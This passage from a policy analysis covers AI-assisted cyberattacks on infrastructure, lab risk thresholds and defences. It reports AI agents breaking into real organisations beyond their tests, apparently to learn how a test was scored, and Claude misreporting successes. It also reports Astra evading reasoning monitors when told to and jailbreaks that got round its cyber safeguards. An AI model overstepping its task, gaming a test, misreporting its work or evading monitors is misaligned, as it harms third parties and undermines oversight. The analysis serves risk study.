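In all the attacks above, a person wanted to break in, but in 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations without being told to. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during incorrectly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

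These cases are good evidence that an attack can begin without a malicious order. They are weaker evidence that an agent doing ordinary office work would attack anyone, because the companies had told these agents to hack something, though not the victims they attacked. People contributed by setting the task and failing to contain the agents.

OpenAI's case also shows how difficult attribution may become. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For about a week, the company could have honestly denied involvement. Such a delay could matter much more if a similar agent had entered a power company's network during an international crisis.

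Leo Simonovich, who runs Siemens Energy's industrial security business, argues in the trade magazine POWER that infrastructure operators should treat these incidents as near misses. He compares the minutes AI takes to exploit a flaw with the months operators take to discover and recover from an incident. His business benefits from such warnings, but the comparison is fair for the first steps of an attack.

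### Why incidents rarely show what AI added

The table separates the evidence that attackers used AI from the evidence about who they were. Its ratings are judgements based on public reports up to December 2026.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Evidence of who was responsible | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Strong: the attacker's own files | None | A login page close to the controls |
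| GTG-1002 | Strong, but from one company | Anthropic's confident attribution to China | Data theft |
| AA26-231A | Five agencies' statement; details withheld | No attacker named | Reading and changing data in controllers |
| Minnesota | None published | Suspected Iranian link | Treatment plant stopped; manual operation |
| British power plant | None published | Suspected Iranian link | Four-day shutdown |
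| French shops | Claims without proof | France's attribution to Iran | Fires and spoiled food |
| Laboratories' own agents | Certain | The companies' own admissions | Intrusions into other organisations |

Even strong evidence that attackers used AI does not show how much difference it made, because nobody can observe the same attack without AI. Suppose a group using AI attacks 30 organisations and breaks into four. Without AI, the group might have had time to attack only ten, but might have prepared each attack better and broken into three. AI would then have added one breach. If the group would otherwise have hired more staff, AI might have saved it money without adding any breaches.

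An AI company can usually see only what attackers do with its own models. In Mexico the attacker used two companies' models, so neither company's records would have covered the whole operation. The hacking agent in the FBI's warning works with models from at least half a dozen developers. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with its developer. A company also can't tell from its logs whether an attack worked. Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so Anthropic would need information from the victims to check Claude's reports.

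Failed attacks are less likely to become public than successful ones. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts with AI and ten succeed. If every success becomes public but only one failure in ten does, outsiders will hear of ten successes and nine failures, and the success rate will look like 53% instead of 10%. The attempt on the controls in Monterrey is public only because Gambit found the attacker's files. Even successful attacks don't always have to be reported. A British government source told The Telegraph, as quoted by World Israel News, that the power plant was far too small to be legally required to report the attack.

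Investigators also learn more about careless attackers than about careful ones. Unit 42 found an AI chat program on a server left open to the internet by attackers whose campaign affected Mexican government ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It inferred some of their other AI use from numbered scripts and repeated corrections, which it calls consistent with AI. People also number their scripts and correct their mistakes, so these traces would be weak evidence without the chat program. A more skilled group would probably have protected the server, which would have kept its use of AI hidden. The known cases may therefore understate what the best attackers do with AI. Failed attempts are also missing from the record, which makes AI look more reliable than it is.

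Most of this evidence is published by companies that also profit from it. Dragos concludes from the Monterrey case that utilities can no longer rely on preventing intrusions and also need the kind of monitoring it sells, although a login page stopped the attacker there. Its statement that AI added no new industrial capability is more credible, because a frightening conclusion would have been better for its business. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes the head of another security company, who said of the same incident that AI was lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". AI companies have mixed interests, since reporting misuse shows that they are vigilant and that their models are powerful, but also that their safeguards failed.

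OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is an entry in a public incident database. AI generated its summary from press coverage, which was based on reports by Gambit and Dragos. The entry, the news articles and the two companies' reports all rest on one set of recovered files, so counting them as separate confirmations would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

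### What investigators would need to record

The August advisory asks victims to report when and where an incident happened, what the attackers did, how many people it affected, what equipment they used and whom to contact. It does not ask about AI, even though its subject is an attack prepared with AI. Victims often could not answer such a question, but investigators who obtain the attackers' files, or a model's logs, could record:

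- how they know that the attackers used AI, and whether the evidence is prompts and logs, software on the attackers' servers, the style of the code or only the timing
- which model and supporting software the attackers used, and whether they had to get round safeguards
- what the model and the people each did at every step, how long it took and which tries failed
- what the same attackers could do before they had the model
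- where the attack stopped, and whether a safeguard, a mistake or the attackers' own choice stopped it

The last two items are particularly useful for a risk model. An attacker's earlier operations are the closest thing to a baseline in a real case, although the attacker may have improved for other reasons. If most attempts with AI stop at the same step, analysts learn that AI has not yet much raised the probability of completing that step.

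To estimate how often AI attacks succeed, investigators would also have to examine a random sample of intrusions at utilities, including failed attempts and incidents too small for mandatory reporting. If they examined only suspected AI attacks, they could not compare those with other intrusions. Utilities might cooperate more readily if they could report confidentially, since fear of lawsuits already discourages them from publishing details.

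Researchers could supply part of the missing comparison by building a test network that resembles the Monterrey utility's and asking people about as skilled as the attacker to find a route to the controls, some with the models the attacker used and some without. They could learn from the surviving files how long the real intrusion took. The AI companies could reconstruct their own agents' intrusions with less guesswork, because they have the full logs and can repeat the same test in a properly isolated network.

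## Setting risk thresholds and choosing which link to strengthen

AI companies must decide how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards, and utilities must decide which defences to pay for. Both have to make these decisions before anyone can determine from incident records how much AI helps attackers.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, such as one catastrophe a century. Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's capabilities before release but can't observe the harm it might later cause.

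To set a capability threshold, a company needs to know which link the capability affects and which test result shows that a model has it. A risk threshold has to account for the whole chain, including the number of attackers, the probability of each step, the defences and the damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that several companies test their models' hacking skills, but few published risk models explain what the results imply for overall risk.

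In the invented example from the risk calculation, if society accepted at most 0.03 catastrophes a year, AI could raise the probability of sufficient process knowledge from 0.2 to 0.5 without exceeding that limit. But if an earlier model had already tripled the probability of coordination, the risk would be 0.036, over the limit before the new model added anything. The same test score can therefore correspond to an acceptable risk one year but not the next, so a company would have to recalculate its capability thresholds whenever another link changed.

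### The companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

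OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached it. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

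All of that evidence concerns ordinary software. OpenAI has a Critical threshold partly because a single attacker might hack industrial systems, but its published case for Astra includes no test on control equipment. The decision is therefore strong evidence that AI can help attackers get into well-defended office networks, but weak evidence about whether it can help them understand industrial processes, coordinate attacks across sites or keep systems down despite repairs.

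The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to this level. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company declared the model Critical and the safeguards sufficient for release at the same time, then released the model two days later. A threshold can do little to force a halt if the same company decides when a model has crossed it and when the safeguards are good enough.

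On the other hand, the delays were expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described pauses across much of its research and promised a revised framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review at each stage of development and was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

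Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, has no threshold for cyberattacks in the version effective from July. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. The policy also requires regular Risk Reports that assess the overall danger, given what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on one of these reports, finds that hacking ability led to more of the changes in that report than anything else, although the subject has no chapter or rating of its own. Assessing everything together may suit a capability that affects many risks, but outsiders can't tell in advance how much hacking ability would make Anthropic hold back a model.

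Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework comes closest to setting a risk threshold. A model crosses its cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the right quantity to use, but the company can't apply the threshold without also modeling the rest of the causal chain. Meta's February 2025 framework started from scenarios, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of them.

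### Legal definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. At the $143 per person-day used for GovAI's grid scenario, a one-day blackout affecting seven million people would cost about $1 billion. A blackout of that size might still fall below the property damage threshold, because much of its cost is lost output rather than damage to property.

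The law's cyber category also covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model could contribute a great deal to a catastrophe by explaining a plant's controls to a human team or writing the team's software, but the attack would not clearly fit that category. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from enabling large, sophisticated attacks on critical systems and other targets, including by lowering barriers for malicious actors. It sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

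The Code and California's SB 53 also differ on risk modelling. Companies that sign the Code agree to model how a risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the method. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 using capability tests alone, while signatories to the Code need something closer to a chain model.

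OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with both. The document adopts the limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion and commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, but its three cyber "risk tiers" describe capabilities and contain no probabilities. The top tier repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold almost word for word, yet that framework defines severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, at least 200 times the legal figure. If OpenAI had derived the capabilities from the amount of damage, they would probably differ between the two documents.

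| Document | Harm it addresses | What it covers in cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High and Critical capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | No separate threshold |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Help with high-impact attacks |
| Meta, 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes | Uniquely enabling a listed attack |
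| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm, with no figure | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks |

Anthropic's policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" in a stricter sense than SB 53 does, and the company addresses the law's definition in separate compliance documents. The policy's lack of a cyber threshold therefore doesn't mean that the company has no cyber rules.

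### Counting only the harm a model adds

Some of these rules exclude harm that attackers could cause anyway. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it asks whether attackers could already have achieved the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because both baselines are fixed, comparisons with them include the combined effect of every model released since. Under a test like Meta's, the baseline moves, because a model is less likely to uniquely enable an attack once attackers have other models that can do the same.

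OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can use another model, while it still hinders defenders. Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and it now publishes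 recommendations for the whole industry that it does not commit to following alone.

The usual objection is that many small increases can add up to a large risk, as with the ten successive models that each raise it by 25%. The problem is harder when companies release similar models at the same time. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and attackers need only one without safeguards to raise the risk from 0.012 to 0.108 catastrophes a year. Once one company has dropped its safeguards, each of the other four can truthfully say that dropping its own would add no risk. If all five drop them, no company can lower the risk by restoring its safeguards alone, but all five together could return it to 0.012.

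OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it. A company that blocks 90% of misuse could drop to 51% if a rival blocked only 50%, and attackers' requests would then succeed almost five times as often. The other conditions are more useful. The public announcement is particularly useful because it lets governments see that voluntary safeguards are failing. A better rule would let a company consider rivals when deciding what to do but still require it to publish the total risk against a fixed baseline, because otherwise the total can grow without appearing in anyone's assessment.

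### Which size of attack should trigger safeguards

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed for that scenario. A model that could help low-skilled attackers coordinate such an attack would probably be more dangerous in other fields, so a company should already have strengthened its safeguards by then. The model's effect on leading states would also be too unclear to serve as a trigger.

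A 10-billion-dollar attack seems a better trigger than a larger one because more attackers might become able to carry it out as models improve. It also requires less coordination and control of the grid for less time, so a company could learn more about it from laboratory tests on a few sites. However, a lower threshold would make it easier to conclude wrongly that a model had crossed it, and the burden of unnecessary restrictions would fall partly on defenders.

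GovAI would keep the larger scenario for understanding cyber risks to infrastructure in general. Larger attacks can also cause more expected damage even if they are less likely. If $10 billion attacks had a 1% chance each year and $100 billion attacks had a 0.2% chance, the smaller attacks would cause expected damage of $100 million a year and the larger ones $200 million. Safeguards against the smaller attack may also do little about the larger one. Blocking help with software flaws makes both harder, but stocks of spare transformers matter mainly for the long blackout, so a government that planned only for the smaller attack might never buy them.

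### Comparing interventions by link

A company can use a threshold to decide when to act, but not which link to strengthen, and much of the chain is outside its control. The company can restrict its own model, but utilities decide how to connect and run their plants, and governments can pay for equipment that no single utility would buy.

| Intervention | Main link affected | Best evidence of effect | Main cost | Main weakness |
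|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on model access | Every step where AI helps | Astra's refusals in tests | Obstructs defenders; monitoring uses computing power | Other models; ways round the safeguards |
| Taking controllers off the internet | Crossing into the control network | Many recent attacks used such connections | Less convenient remote maintenance | Intruders can come through the office network |
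| Network separation | Crossing into the control network | Slowed AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory | New equipment and redesigned networks | Weak set-up; staff who carry files across |
| AI-assisted repair of flaws | Entering the office network | AI finds flaws that people missed | Testing and installing each fix | Slow installation in plants |
| Manual operation | Outlasting repair | Short blackouts in Ukraine | Trained crews and suitable equipment | Automation; too few staff |
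| Spare equipment | Outlasting repair | Experience with ordinary breakdowns | Expensive parts that may sit unused for years | Sites need different parts |

Access limits are unusual because they affect several steps at once. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, 8.5% of requests succeeded with Astra, compared with 41% with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again, and five independent attempts would give a 36% chance of at least one success. But a long attack needs many forbidden answers, and each refusal gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. OpenAI also limits Astra's most advanced hacking functions to selected testers at first, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow.

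These limits have drawbacks. OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. In August it estimated that monitoring its models during research used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to.

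Access limits mainly delay attackers, because freely downloadable models have trailed the leading ones by some months. In the invented example, keeping attackers from the new capabilities for six months would prevent 0.048 expected catastrophes in total. Repairs good enough to halve the probability of the last step would prevent 0.054 every year for as long as attackers had those capabilities. The delay is still valuable, but much less so if utilities don't use it to strengthen other links.

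Removing controllers from the internet is probably the cheapest way to prevent small attacks. Lohn lists control over the layout of their own networks among defenders' advantages, and a utility can use that control without knowing which flaws an attacker has found. The utility then has to replace direct connections with a more controlled form of remote access, or send staff to sites they used to manage remotely. The benefit is smaller for a very large blackout, because the power stations and substations that matter most to a regional grid are less likely to have exposed their controls to begin with.

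Network separation protects against more capable intruders, but a utility has to maintain it, because every new link for a supplier or for sharing business data can weaken it. One-way gateways are the strongest form of separation. They suit plants that only need to report readings, but they are hard to use where staff have to send commands remotely.

Manual operation and spare equipment work whether or not the attackers use AI, so their value depends less on forecasts of AI capabilities. Manual operation kept the blackouts in Ukraine short, and utilities can preserve it by holding drills and choosing equipment with manual controls. Spares cost much more, especially large transformers. Companies could reduce the cost by sharing a stock, and standard designs would make the stock useful at more sites. But standard designs would also let attackers reuse one method at many sites, as they could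 in the French shops.

There is little public data on which measures give a utility the most for its money, so a utility would need its own estimates to find the link whose probability is cheapest to halve. Halving the probability of a second link as well would cut the risk to a quarter, provided that the two measures fail independently. Model safeguards and network monitoring might both fail against the same skilled attacker, while a trained crew with manual controls could probably still work.

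### Why defenders' AI helps less in a plant

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence and nine that it favours attack. He concluded that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to which side gains. For infrastructure, much depends on how quickly operators can act on what AI finds.

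Finding and fixing flaws faster helps an office more than a plant that must wait for a planned outage to install the fix. In a hypothetical example, people need ten days to find a flaw and write a fix, and an office needs five more to install it. AI that does the first part in one day cuts the total from 15 days to six. If a plant needs 170 days to test the fix and wait for an outage, the same AI cuts the total only from 180 days to 171.

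A published fix also helps attackers, because it can show them where the flaw is. If they used to need 30 days to turn the flaw into an attack, the office was already safe by then. With AI they might need one day, which would leave the office exposed for four days and increase the plant's exposure from 140 days to 169. Most of the plant's exposure existed before AI, so faster attacks change its position less than its long wait suggests. The bigger change may be the number of flaws found. If AI finds ten times as many, operators will have ten times as many fixes to test before the next outage, and attackers will have more published flaws to choose from in the meantime.

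Operators can avoid some of the delay by blocking the route to a flawed device instead of changing the device. AI could help them work out which flaws an intruder could reach, so that they deal with those first. It could also analyse network traffic for signs of intruders without interrupting the process. Both uses seem more promising in a plant than automatic repair, since a faulty repair could cause an outage. For similar reasons, Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability among the attackers' advantages.

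Access to defensive AI is also uneven. In 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which according to CSIS offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government to test its Mythos model and use it to find and fix flaws before its wider release. Most of the direct benefit goes to large companies. A town's water utility would benefit mainly when its suppliers fixed their products, and it would still have to install the fixes. CSIS also criticises Anthropic for publishing little about the flaws Mythos found, because other networks remain vulnerable. Publishing everything at once would help organisations that can install fixes quickly, but it could increase the risk to plants that have to wait for an outage to install them.

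Small utilities also need help that doesn't depend on AI. CSIS reports that funding cuts have affected the US centres through which companies share information about attacks, and that some centres now charge membership fees. A government service that shares warning signs automatically is still free, but a congressional research report found that participation in such programmes, and their value, varied. CSIS wants the government to fund free programmes first. CISA is supposed to lead the civilian response but has no clear authority to direct other agencies, so CSIS also proposes a physical operations centre where agencies could coordinate if an attack disrupted their communications.

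That proposal would strengthen the last link, recovery, where many organisations have to work together. Credits for AI models would do little to help with recovery. After a regional blackout, crews would need to know which sites to restart first, who could release spare equipment and how to reach each other without telephones. They could practise all of this before an attack.
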